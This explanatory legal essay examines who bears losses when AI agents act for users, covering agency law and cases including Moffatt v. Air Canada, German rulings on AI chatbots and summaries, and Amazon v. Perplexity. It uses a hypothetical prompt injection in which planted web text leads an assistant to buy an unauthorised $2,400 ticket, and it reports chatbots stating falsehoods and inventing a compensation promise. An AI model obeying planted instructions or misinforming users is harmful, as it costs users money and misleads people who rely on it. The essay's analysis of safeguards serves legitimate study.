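# Who bears the consequences when an AI agent acts for someone, and whether that party can be reliably protected

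## The parties, the basic law of agency, and two kinds of protection

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as a web browser, a payment card or access to a company's files. A chatbot that only produces text can mislead its reader, but a person still has to act on the text before anything happens. An AI agent spends the money, deletes the file or sends the promise itself, and if the action is wrong, someone suffers a loss. Few legal systems have rules written for such software, so lawyers apply older rules about people who act for others, carelessness and defective goods. The American law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, which has surveyed these approaches, considers it unsettled who is responsible in the United States and expects no single answer to fit every case.

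### The wrong plane ticket

Suppose a user, meaning the person or firm that gives an AI agent its task, asks an AI assistant to buy a refundable plane ticket for under $600. The assistant searches the web and opens a page where a stranger has planted a line telling any AI system to book a particular fare at once. The assistant follows the line and buys a non-refundable ticket for $2,400. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection. The attacker plants text in material that an AI agent reads, and the agent follows the text as if it were an instruction.

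Four parties could end up paying: the user, the deployer, the developer or a third party. The deployer is the company that uses an AI agent in its own business or offers it to users, which here is the company whose app the user opened. The developer trained the model or built the agent, and is sometimes the same firm as the deployer. A third party is anyone affected who doesn't use, deploy or develop the agent. The most obvious one here is the airline, which loses a sale if it has to give the money back. The stranger who planted the text should pay before any of them, but victims of such attacks can rarely find the attacker, let alone collect.

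Three facts about a loss are easy to confuse: who suffers it first, who is legally liable for it, and who is left with it. The user suffers it first, because $2,400 leaves the user's account that evening. A party is liable if a court would order it to pay, and several parties may be liable, or none. The loss bearer is the party left with the cost once every legal claim has succeeded or failed.

A loss can pass through several parties. Suppose the airline refuses a refund, the user claims against the deployer, and the deployer pays back the full $2,400. The deployer then claims against the developer, whose contract caps such claims at $1,000. The user suffered the loss first and both companies were liable, but the deployer ends up bearing $1,400 and the developer $1,000. If instead the deployer's terms of service exclude the user's claim, or the user decides that $2,400 is not worth a lawsuit,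 the user is both the first to suffer and the loss bearer. Frankfurt Kurnit expects many of the early disputes to be between companies, with deployers demanding that their suppliers cover losses and suppliers disclaiming responsibility. A contract between two companies does not bind a consumer who never signed it, though the consumer's own agreement with the deployer may similarly limit what the consumer can recover.

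### Acting through another person

Agency law developed around people who act through other people, such as a trader who sends a buyer to market or a company whose manager signs contracts for it. An agent acts on behalf of, and under the control of, a person or company called the principal. The law lets principals act through agents, and Dalley stresses in *A Theory of Agency Law* that it also keeps them from escaping the consequences. Otherwise, Desai and Riedl (2026) write in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, principals would keep the profitable contracts their agents made and disown the bad ones, and nobody could safely deal with an agent.

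The standard American summary of these rules is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which is not a statute but is often followed by courts. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) reproduces the official text. Agency arises when one person, the principal, shows that another person, the agent, is to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees in words or by conduct. The relationship is fiduciary, which means that the agent owes the principal loyalty. A human assistant who books a more expensive airline because it pays a commission breaks that duty, even if the traveller never finds out.

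Authority is the power that a principal gives an agent to act for it. An agent has *actual authority* if, when acting, it reasonably believes from what the principal has said or done that the principal wants the act. The word "reasonably" matters because nobody can spell out every detail of a task. Desai and Riedl imagine a boss who, at three in the afternoon, hands an assistant an urgent document that must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant chooses a courier at $150, although others charge $100 and $75. The boss never mentioned couriers or prices, but given the hurry, a sensible assistant could think the expensive service acceptable, so the authority probably covers it.

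In the plane ticket example, by contrast, a human assistant told to buy a refundable fare under $600 could not reasonably believe that the traveller wanted a non-refundable one at four times the price. The planted text would not justify that belief either, because the belief must rest on the principal's own words or conduct, and a stranger wrote the text.

The traveller may still be bound to the airline, which knows nothing of the traveller's instructions. *Apparent authority* arises when a third party reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that someone has authority to act for the principal. As Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains, actual authority depends on the agent's reasonable belief and apparent authority on the third party's. Suppose the traveller has told the airline that a certain assistant handles all bookings, and has never mentioned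 a price ceiling. When the assistant orders the $2,400 fare, the airline can reasonably believe the order is authorized, and the traveller owes the price. Apparent authority lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably believe in it, even if the traveller has already fired the assistant.

A principal can also adopt an unauthorised act afterwards, which the Restatement calls *ratification*. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third of Agency* (2018) quotes the Restatement's definition, "the affirmance of a prior act done by another". Ratification gives the act the same effect as if the agent had acted with actual authority. A traveller who learns of the $2,400 ticket and flies on it anyway has probably ratified the purchase.

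The 2018 case shows the limits of ratification. A marketing firm had sent an unlawful text-message advertisement, and the plaintiff argued that three lenders and two other marketing companies had ratified it. The federal appeals court disagreed. Four of the five defendants had nothing to ratify, because the sender was not their agent and had not claimed to be. The fifth did have an agency relationship with the sender, but it neither knew of the violation nor had information that would have led a reasonable person to investigate. Ratification therefore depends heavily on knowledge, so a user who has not yet opened the airline's confirmation email has not ratified the booking.

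Besides making contracts, agents sometimes injure people and damage things. Under the Restatement, an employer is liable for a tort (a civil wrong other than a breach of contract) that an employee commits within the scope of employment, even if the employer was not at fault. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. An employee, for this purpose, is an agent, paid or unpaid, whose principal controls or has the right to control how the work gets done. The scope of employment covers assigned work and other conduct under the employer's control, but not an independent course of conduct that serves no purpose of the employer.

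### The missing debtor

In all of these situations, a human agent who oversteps can owe the principal money, because the Restatement requires agents to stay within their actual authority and follow lawful instructions. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent who is allowed $100 for shipping, spends $150, and has to make up the $50. By the same reasoning, a human assistant who bought the $2,400 ticket would owe the traveller at least the $1,800 above the limit. Apparent authority protects the airline by holding the traveller to the sale, and the traveller can recover from the assistant.

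An AI agent cannot fill that last place, because in law it is not an agent. The Restatement's definition requires two persons, and Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on agency, rules out machines and computer programs even where they serve as intermediaries. Under the Restatement's commentary, which Powell discusses in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, a person for these purposes is anyone or anything with the capacity to hold legal rights and owe legal duties. Human beings have this capacity, and so do corporations and governments, by virtue of the laws that create them. Animals and objects do not, and the commentary groups computer programs with them, as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Powell notes that the commentary qualifies this classification with the words "at present" and argues that the law should recognise autonomous systems as persons, though this remains a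 proposal.

Consent is the other obstacle, because agency begins when the agent agrees to act under the principal's control. Desai and Riedl point out that software cannot enter a consensual relationship with a human. A user switches the software on, and even if it displays the words "I agree", it takes on no obligation and has no money to meet one.

English law reaches a similar result in a different way. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of legal experts, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a non-binding statement drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. It covers harm that nobody intended. According to Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, the statement's position is that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system's own acts, because the system is not a legal person. An employer can still be liable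 if a human employee acts wrongfully while using AI. If a clerk on a company's travel desk carelessly let the assistant buy the ticket, the company could be liable for the clerk's carelessness under the ordinary rule about employers.

If the assistant is only an instrument, the law still has to decide whose act the purchase was. Attribution is the legal step of treating an act done through an AI agent as the act of a particular person or company. American statutes on electronic commerce have long allowed contracts without human involvement. Under the Minnesota Statutes' *325L.14 Automated Transactions*, two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract between them even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. (The phrase is a statutory label for software and does not make the software an agent in the Restatement's sense.) The airline's booking system and the user's assistant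 could thus conclude a sale without either owner knowing. The statute leaves the terms of that sale to the rest of contract law, and a user who wants to get out of the sale has to find a ground there.

Model rules from the European Law Institute (ELI) would give consumers more protection. According to *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), Article 22 limits how far a digital assistant's actions are attributed to the consumer when they depart from what the consumer could reasonably expect. Buying a $2,400 fare despite a $600 limit would probably qualify. But if the sale does not bind the user, the airline may have to refund a ticket it sold in good faith. Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, raised this concern about fairness to traders at the webinar. She also doubted that calling the assistants "tools" took the rules as far from agency law as their drafters intended. The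 rules are a model for legislators and are not yet binding.

Unlike the software, the company behind it is a legal person, so it can be an agent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let discrimination claims go ahead on the theory that Workday, which supplied AI tools for screening job applicants, could be liable as an agent of the employers who used them. A traveller might similarly argue that the deployer, which undertook to book the flight, was the true agent and owed a duty to obey instructions. It is disputed whether courts should stretch agency law to cover software in this way or leave it alone and use other doctrines.

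### Liability without an agency relationship

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused foreseeable harm. Everyone in the ticket case could be a defendant, including the deployer for offering an assistant that could spend without limit and the developer for inadequate testing. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the UK taskforce's view that a court may reduce damages where a user ignored warnings or failed to step in when errors first appeared. This defence cannot defeat the claim entirely.

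Two of the taskforce's conclusions could apply to prompt injection, and they lead to different results. A developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm that an AI system causes when acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. But neither is likely to be liable when a bad actor misuses the system, unless it was obviously dangerous or they had the power to prevent the misuse and should have used it. The ticket purchase was both an autonomous act and the result of a stranger's misuse. A user's lawyer would argue that prompt injection is a well-known attack, so a company that gives an assistant a payment card and lets it read the open web should foresee it. The company's lawyer would reply that no known training method stops every such attack, and that reasonable care does not mean perfect care. The outcome would then depend largely on what else the company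 could have done, such as putting a spending limit on the card.

Strict liability is liability for harm even if the defendant was not careless. Product liability, which is strict in many legal systems, makes the manufacturers and sellers of a defective product liable for the harm it causes. American claimants might allege that the assistant's design was defective because it required no human approval for expensive purchases, or that the supplier failed to warn of its weaknesses. In Britain the Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products, but Whittaker reports that a purely software system is unlikely to count as "goods" under it. The Law Commission, which advises on reform of English law, intends to review the point.

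The traveller's loss is also difficult to recover because it is *pure economic loss*, meaning lost money that does not follow from injury or damage to property. English and American courts often refuse to award damages for such loss in negligence unless the defendant had taken on some special responsibility towards the claimant. After a bad purchase, the contract between user and deployer may therefore matter more than any general duty of care, and the deployer usually writes that contract.

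Since January 1, 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This keeps companies from shifting blame onto software that cannot pay. The law does not specify which company should pay, and a claimant must still establish negligence or another ground of liability.

### Preventing the purchase

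Most of these rules apply after the harm has occurred. If a court orders the deployer to reimburse the user, the deployer bears the $2,400 loss instead, but the money has still been spent on a ticket nobody wanted. The law can also prevent some harm, because judges can forbid some conduct in advance and the prospect of paying damages makes people careful. But software, as Desai and Riedl note, lacks the awareness of penalties that restrains a rational person. Liability can make an AI agent safer only by influencing the people and firms that build, offer or use it.

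A technical barrier works before the money moves. *Structural protection* is a barrier that makes a harmful act impossible whatever the model outputs, as long as stated assumptions hold. Suppose the user gives the assistant a prepaid card with $600 on it and no other means of payment. Even if the planted text takes over the assistant completely, the airline will not get $2,400. This works only if the card issuer enforces the limit on the total, since four separate charges of $600 would otherwise add up to $2,400. The assistant must also have no access to a second card saved in the browser and no way to top up the first one.

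Even then, the barrier blocks only the act it was designed to block. The agent could still use the same card to buy a non-refundable ticket for $590, which would also break the user's instructions.

*Probabilistic protection* makes a harmful act less frequent but leaves it possible. Examples include training a model to ignore commands on web pages and having another AI model check each purchase for signs of manipulation. A guardrail, which is a check outside the model that can allow, change or block a proposed action before it happens, can be structural or probabilistic. One that compares the price with $600 gives the same answer every time, while one that relies on an AI model's judgement of whether a purchase "looks right" will sometimes be wrong. Both kinds of protection can be used against prompt injection, and the CaMeL system is an attempt at the structural kind.

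Desai and Riedl are optimistic about structural barriers. An AI agent usually deals with a shop through an API, a fixed set of requests that one program will accept from another, and it cannot buy anything unless the seller's system accepts the order. They think such engineering is arguably stronger than the legal discipline on human agents, because a program can be made to report to its user with "little room to disobey", while a human agent can keep quiet. The argument holds for limits that someone has built in. An airline's API that offers both fares would have accepted the $2,400 order because the user's ceiling was not built into it.

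Human approval is hard to classify as one kind of protection. Article 6 of the European Law Institute's rules would require suppliers to let consumers confirm or object to an assistant's transactions. If the payment system waits for the user to click, no purchase can go through without a click, which is a structural protection. But after fifty correct bookings, many people will click without reading the fare conditions, so approval only makes buying the wrong ticket less likely.

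### Small failure rates over many actions

A protection that fails once in a thousand times sounds reliable, and for a single booking it is. AI agents, however, act over and over. Let *p* be the chance that any one action fails. The chance that it goes well is 1 − *p*, and if the actions are independent, the chance that *n* of them all go well is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one failure is what remains:

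1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.1% and *n* = 1,000, this comes to 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Other combinations show how quickly a good rate wears away:

| Chance of failure per action | 100 actions | 1,000 actions | 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |

To keep the chance of any failure in 1,000 actions below 1%, the failure rate would have to be about one in 100,000.

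The same error rate affects a traveller and a deployer differently. A traveller who books ten flights a year at *p* = 0.1% has about a 1% chance of getting a bad ticket that year, but would be hit hard by one. A deployer that handles a million bookings can expect around a thousand bad tickets. If each costs $1,800 more than it should, the total is $1.8 million, or $1.80 a booking, which the company could add to its fee. Because the deployer can predict these losses and spread them across its customers, there is a practical case for placing them on the deployer, regardless of fault.

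Independence means that a failure in one action makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely. This is often doubtful for AI agents, because thousands of users may rely on copies of the same model, and a planted line that fools one copy will probably fool the others. If failures cluster while the average rate stays the same, the chance of seeing any failure in a given period falls below the formula's figure, but each episode involves more failures. In the extreme case, all 1,000 bookings fail together or none does, so the chance of any failure is only 0.1%, but if it happens, all 1,000 tickets are wrong.

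The average rate may also change. A developer can measure *p* on ordinary web pages, but an attacker can try different wordings until one works and then put it on every page they can reach. A deployer that had set aside $1.80 a booking could go months without a claim and then face several hundred in an afternoon.

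## Air Canada's chatbot and Google's AI summaries: companies answer for what their systems say

Courts have begun to decide whether companies must absorb the losses their AI systems cause. The clearest rulings so far concern chatbots and search summaries, which only produce text and leave a person to act on it. These rulings are still relevant to AI agents. The companies argued that they should not have to answer for the harmful words because the software produced them by itself, and anyone deploying an agent might try the same defence.

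### The bereavement fare

The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, and asked its chatbot about the reduced fares the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. According to the chatbot, a customer who had already travelled could still get the lower fare by applying within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt bought an outbound ticket for 794.98 Canadian dollars and, a few days later, a return for $845.38, then applied for the reduction on November 17. Air Canada refused. In February 2023 a representative admitted by email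 that the chatbot had provided "misleading words", but the airline still paid nothing.

Before the tribunal, Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot", but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, took this to mean, in his words rather than the airline's, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and the airline was responsible for everything on the website, whether the information came from a fixed page or a chatbot. The argument would have failed for a human clerk too, because an employer is ordinarily liable for what a clerk carelessly tells customers at work. Calling the chatbot a servant would therefore have made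 the airline's position worse.

Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada owed the duty because it was a service provider and Moffatt was its customer. Moffatt's loss was purely economic, and courts are usually reluctant to compensate such losses in negligence, but a business that answers its own customers' questions is a fairly easy case for an exception. Moffatt's reliance was reasonable because a customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not.

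The tribunal found Air Canada careless on very little evidence. The airline said nothing about how the chatbot worked, and Rivers inferred a lack of reasonable care from the wrong answer and the airline's failure to justify it. A company that could show how it had tested its chatbot might do better. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms without filing them, so the tribunal did not decide whether a well-drafted exclusion would have defeated the claim.

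Moffatt won $650.88 in damages, the difference between the fares paid and the cost of the same flights at a bereavement fare of about $380 each way. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02. (The damages appear to be $20 too low. The two tickets add up to $1,640.36, but Rivers used $1,630.36, and the listed components of the cheaper outbound flight add up to $464.23, but Rivers used $474.23.) Moffatt bore the loss at first, and nearly all of it shifted to the airline only after fifteen months of emails and a formal claim. Many travellers would probably have taken the $200 coupon Air Canada offered.

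### Google's summary of a publisher

Unlike Moffatt, a customer who had asked the chatbot a question, the claimants in the main German case were third parties who had not queried Google's system. In January 2026, a search for Verlagshaus24, a Munich publisher's online shop, together with the German word for "scam" produced an "AI Overview", a generated summary that Google displays with its search results. Google's autocomplete had suggested the word "scam". The summary began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices, including luring customers into unwanted subscriptions and changing its name to avoid being traced. The system had apparently confused the publisher with unrelated companies.

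The publishing house and a related company complained on February 2. Google sent them to an online form and three weeks later asked for more information. In a judgment dated May 28, a Munich regional court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims (LG München I, 2026). Google told reporters that it would appeal (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*), so the ruling was not yet final when the press covered it in June.

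German law lets the victim of an unlawful interference demand that the person responsible stop it, even if that person was not at fault. As Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains, courts distinguish between direct interferers, who cause the harm themselves, and indirect ones, who contribute to somebody else's. A search engine that lists links is an indirect interferer and has to act only once someone notifies it of an obvious violation. Google claimed this lighter treatment for its summaries. (The English translation that PPC Land (2026) published renders the German term as "vicarious liability", which is misleading, because the dispute had nothing to do with employers and employees.)

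The court treated Google as a direct interferer. The summary answered the query in its own words and structure, and it contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The source listed first did not mention the publishers. The court attributed the results to Google because Google had introduced the AI, offered it to users, and was the only one able to influence the algorithms.

Earlier German rulings had spared search engines from checking what they list, because the internet would be unusable without search engines and they have no contact with the people who write the pages. The court found that neither reason applied to Google's AI summaries. Users can navigate the internet with ordinary links, and Google can compare its summary with the underlying pages without contacting anyone. The judges also noted that the publishers could not sue the linked websites, which had never made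 the false claims. If Google had to respond only to obvious violations, the victim of a falsehood that takes some research to expose would therefore have nobody to sue.

Google also argued that users could check the summary against the links and knew not to trust AI output blindly. The court accepted that this might be true, but held that a speaker normally remains liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it by researching further. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper front pages, since many people read a headline and never open the paper. The summary was likewise complete in itself and gave no indication that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if users had to check every link. Rivers had similarly noted that Air Canada could not explain why customers should check one part of its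 website against another. A prominent warning might weaken the German reasoning somewhat, because the court relied partly on the absence of one.

Google also gained little from treating the summary as an opinion. The court accepted that some of the text was opinion and that Google could in principle invoke freedom of expression, but it gave this interest little weight because the opinion came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction. Google therefore had to answer for the words as its own, with little of the protection a human critic would have had.

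The publishers obtained an injunction, backed by fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. They did not ask for damages, which under the German Civil Code would ordinarily require fault, so they will not recover any sales lost while the false summary was online unless they win another claim. The court suggested comparing each summary with its sources, which would probably have caught the invented connections in this case. At Google's scale, however, the comparison would have to be automated, and models sometimes misjudge whether a text supports a claim, so the protection would be probabilistic.

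Not all German courts have accepted this kind of liability, though Vetrugno sees them converging on it. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) describes a June 1 decision in which a Berlin regional court refused to attribute AI search summaries to the search engine's operator. The judges thought that users understand such text as a digest of other people's websites and that the operator supplies only the technical framework. The claims concerned trademarks and unfair competition rather than a company's reputation, so the two rulings do not formally conflict. But their views of what an ordinary reader takes the summary to be are hard to reconcile, and a higher court will probably have to choose between them.

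### The doctors' chatbot

Companies have a weaker case when the chatbot speaks for them on their own site. On May 12, 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against Aesthetify, a German company that offers cosmetic treatments. Its two managing directors, who perform treatments and appear in public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, are doctors but not specialists in plastic surgery. When someone asked the website's chatbot whether they were specialists, it said yes and offered to book an appointment. The court ordered the company to stop the false claims and to pay €260 towards the cost of the warning letter. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published the judgment.

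Aesthetify made a better version of Air Canada's argument. It said that the chatbot worked autonomously on statistical probabilities, that no human had chosen any particular answer, and that an outside contractor had built the system using only the company's own accurate texts. The court assumed much of this was true and still treated the answers as Aesthetify's own conduct. Germany's highest civil court had already ruled in 2021 that a company acts through software that assembles contracts without human involvement, and the Hamm judges saw no important legal difference. The company had chosen to use the chatbot and could control what it was allowed to say. The chatbot was also not a third party whose misconduct the company had merely failed to prevent.

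The changes Aesthetify made after the complaint were the best evidence that it controlled the chatbot. Its contractor added an instruction to answer neutrally when asked about specialist titles, and a filter that deletes *Facharzt*, the German word for a medical specialist, from the output. The instruction is probabilistic protection, since a model may not follow it. The filter is structural protection against that one word if every answer passes through it, but the chatbot could still describe the two doctors as fully qualified plastic surgeons.

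The court also held, in the alternative, that Aesthetify could reasonably have made these changes before launch, since they proved so easy afterwards. This is somewhat unfair as a general argument, because a filter is easy to write once someone has pointed out the sentence to block. It is more convincing here because a company can expect people considering cosmetic surgery to ask about a surgeon's qualifications. The court did not decide what would happen if a user provoked a false answer with leading questions.

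CADE's *Chinese court rules AI developer not automatically liable for hallucination errors* describes a much more cautious approach, discussed below. But DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests, based on the Hamm and Moffatt decisions, that courts may be moving towards what is effectively strict liability for chatbots on companies' own websites. The two cases support this only in part. Moffatt was formally a negligence case, against an airline that offered hardly any evidence of care, and Hamm was mainly about an order to stop. Neither decision made a demonstrably careful company compensate a customer for a loss. The court in Hamm also allowed a further appeal, and DLA Piper had found no comparable American ruling by June 2026.

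### A chatbot's promise in Hangzhou

A Chinese case tested whether a company must keep a promise that its chatbot invented. Li (2026) reports in *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* that in June 2025 a man surnamed Liang used an AI platform to look up a university for a sibling's college application. The chatbot made up a campus and kept repeating that it existed. According to Sixth Tone, when Liang presented proof, the chatbot offered 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) in compensation if the information was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued the developer there for nearly 10,000 yuan.

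The court dismissed the claim in January 2026. Gowling WLG notes that neither side appealed and the judgment is final. The claim based on the AI's promise failed because the AI "does not possess civil subject status", meaning that it is not a person in law, and the court did not accept that its words expressed legal intent. The claim based on false information also failed. CADE reports that the court classified the AI's output as a service rather than a product and required Liang to prove both fault and actual damage.

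The chatbot's lack of legal personality thus helped opposite sides in Canada and China. It left the airline in Moffatt with nobody else to blame, while in Hangzhou it meant that nobody had made the promise. The results are easier to reconcile given what each user could reasonably believe. An airline might well accept refund applications for 90 days, and its own website is a natural place to learn about it. Hardly anyone would suppose that a developer had authorised its chatbot to stake 100,000 yuan on the location of a campus. Moffatt had also spent money in reliance on the answer, while Liang did not prove a loss and bears any time or trouble that the false information about the campus caused.

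### Contracts made without human review

None of these courts had to decide whether a person is bound by a contract that software made, which is the airline's question in the plane ticket example. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law that most US states have enacted, addresses this question in section 14. The Minnesota provision described in the first section, on contracts that no human has reviewed, is based on section 14. The federal E-SIGN Act, passed in 2000, contains a related rule.

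Baker McKenzie considers E-SIGN's definition of an "electronic agent" broad enough to cover modern AI agents. The definition includes a computer program used "independently to initiate an action" without human review at the time. Under the Act, nobody may deny a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

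The traveller with the unwanted $2,400 ticket therefore cannot escape the sale just because no human approved it. But the airline still has to show that the purchase is attributable to the traveller, and E-SIGN gives no test for this. Baker McKenzie reads the clause as letting courts decide when attribution is appropriate.

Whether the traveller is bound could depend on which test a court chose. Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that the decision to deploy a system for transactions supplies the intent that a contract needs. By that standard the traveller is probably bound, because they switched on the assistant to buy a ticket. If a court borrowed actual authority instead, the $600 limit would give the traveller a good defence. Apparent authority would help the airline, because an order from the traveller's account, with valid card details, shows no sign of a limit. A court that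 wanted to protect ordinary commerce would probably side with the airline and leave the traveller to claim against the deployer.

### Does agency law fit software?

Gervais and Nay see electronic contracting as one example of a wider pattern. They argue that the law has never judged intent solely by what went on in someone's mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case, a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court held him to the sale because his words and conduct had looked serious to the buyer. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, of crimes that require intent. Gervais and Nay conclude that courts can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional where a legal rule calls for it, and attribute that conduct to an identifiable human principal, without deciding whether the software has a mind or making it a legal person.

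The Canadian and German cases support the conclusion, since courts held Air Canada, Google and Aesthetify responsible without giving their software any legal status. They give less support to the idea that agency law should be used to reach it. Rivers treated the chatbot as part of a website, and the Hamm court called the one in its case a technical tool. The Hangzhou ruling is also compatible with the theory, under which attribution depends on context, because the developer in Liang's case had offered a system for answering questions rather than making deals.

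Gervais and Nay's list of doctrines includes *respondeat superior*, the employer's vicarious liability. A serious objection, also reflected in the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement, is that vicarious liability requires someone else to have committed a wrong. If an employee carelessly misinforms a customer, the employee is liable, and the employer becomes liable as well. Software owes no duty of care, so it cannot commit a wrong for which the company could be vicariously liable.

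The objection did not matter in Moffatt, because Rivers found that the airline itself had been careless. It did not matter in Munich or Hamm either, because the courts treated the false statements as the companies' own and did not need to find fault before ordering them to stop. It would matter if a customer wanted damages from a company that had been careful. Suppose a booking company tests its assistant thoroughly, and the assistant still gets one booking in a thousand wrong. If human clerks had made those mistakes through carelessness, the company would owe compensation for each one, however well it had trained its staff. When software makes them, the customers have a claim in negligence only if the company itself was careless. California's AB 316 doesn't change this, because, as DLA Piper notes, a company can still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

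A court could fill the gap by treating the software's mistake as if an employee had made it, which Gervais and Nay's approach seems to allow. It would then need a way to judge whether a program had been "careless". The court could compare the program with a reasonable human clerk, but an AI system may make far fewer mistakes than a clerk overall and still make some that no clerk would. Legislators could instead avoid the comparison by openly imposing strict liability.

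Cheong and colleagues warn in *Agents Aren't Agents* that the analogy with human agents hides how AI systems are built and controlled. A human agent normally serves one principal, and agency law exists partly to keep the agent's self-interest in check. Several parties control an AI agent at once. One company trains the model, another may host it, a third adds its own instructions, and the user comes last. The developer's instructions usually override the user's for safety reasons, so the system cannot give the user undivided loyalty. A system that always obeyed the user would also be dangerous, because it would carry out illegal requests.

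It can be hard to tell who the principal is. Cheong and colleagues imagine a traveller who asks an airline's own AI agent to find a flight from San Francisco to Seattle for under $300. The agent belongs to the airline, even though it seems to be working for the traveller, so in agency terms the traveller is at most an outsider dealing with the airline's representative. Moffatt was in much the same position. An assistant that the traveller supplies is harder to classify, and in *Amazon v. Perplexity* the parties dispute whether the user should count as the one who acts.

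Their warning has limited force against the court decisions, because agency law treats when a principal must answer to outsiders separately from what an agent owes the principal. The decided cases concern the first question, where the number of companies behind a system need not matter much to the claimant. Aesthetify's contractor had built the chatbot, but the Hamm court held Aesthetify responsible for the contractor's work and left the two of them to settle who would pay. The consumer association did not have to work out whose instruction or training data had caused the error.

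The analogy may mislead people about the second job. A user who thinks of a booking assistant as a personal agent may assume that it has to look for the best fare, even if the deployer earns a commission from one airline. Cheong and colleagues argue that only the company providing the service could plausibly be the legal agent, and that it would have to take full responsibility for what the software does. But they also point out that a contract can change an agent's duties, and that providers often use their terms of service to cap their liability or send disputes to arbitration. The traveller may then have a legal agent with a duty of loyalty and still be unable to recover most of the $2,400.

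## Amazon v. Perplexity: the user as the one who acts

Air Canada and Aesthetify ran their chatbots on their own websites, and the courts treated the chatbots' words as the companies' own. It is harder to say who acts when a shopper uses one company's AI agent in another company's online store. In August 2026, the first American appeals court to consider the question decided that, under the federal law against hacking, the shopper is the one who acts.

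### Amazon's lawsuit

Perplexity, an AI startup, makes a web browser called Comet. Its optional AI agent, the Assistant, can find a product on Amazon and order it from the user's account. Amazon had objected to AI agents shopping on its site before Comet existed. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Perplexity agreed about a year before Amazon's lawsuit to stop using agents there, then started again when it released Comet. Amazon tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, but neither kept the Assistant out.

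The two companies disagreed mainly about disclosure. A browser identifies itself to each website with a line of text called the user-agent string. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) recounts that Perplexity chose not to use this string to disclose that an AI agent was active. Disclosure would have let Amazon block the agent. Amazon sued on November 4, 2025, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud for hiding when its Comet browser was shopping on a person's behalf.

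Amazon said it was worried about security and a "degraded shopping experience". According to FindLaw, Perplexity replied that Amazon was more worried that shoppers would see fewer advertisements. Both could be true, since an assistant that goes straight to a product skips the advertisements and may also choose badly.

On March 9, 2026, federal district judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a lawsuit continues. She found the question close, but Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that she thought Amazon was likely to win because Perplexity lacked Amazon's permission to enter customers' accounts, whether or not the customers had given theirs. Her order barred Perplexity's agents from the protected parts of Amazon's site and, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction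 Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*, required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data it had obtained through them. She delayed the order for a week to allow an appeal. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the appeals court suspended the order before it took effect. Comet's users could therefore keep shopping on Amazon throughout.

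### Who "accesses" Amazon's computers

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal law, makes hacking a crime and lets victims sue. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or beyond what it was authorised to do, and by doing so obtained information from a protected computer, which includes nearly any computer used for interstate business. Amazon also had to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, and Judge Chesney accepted that it had.

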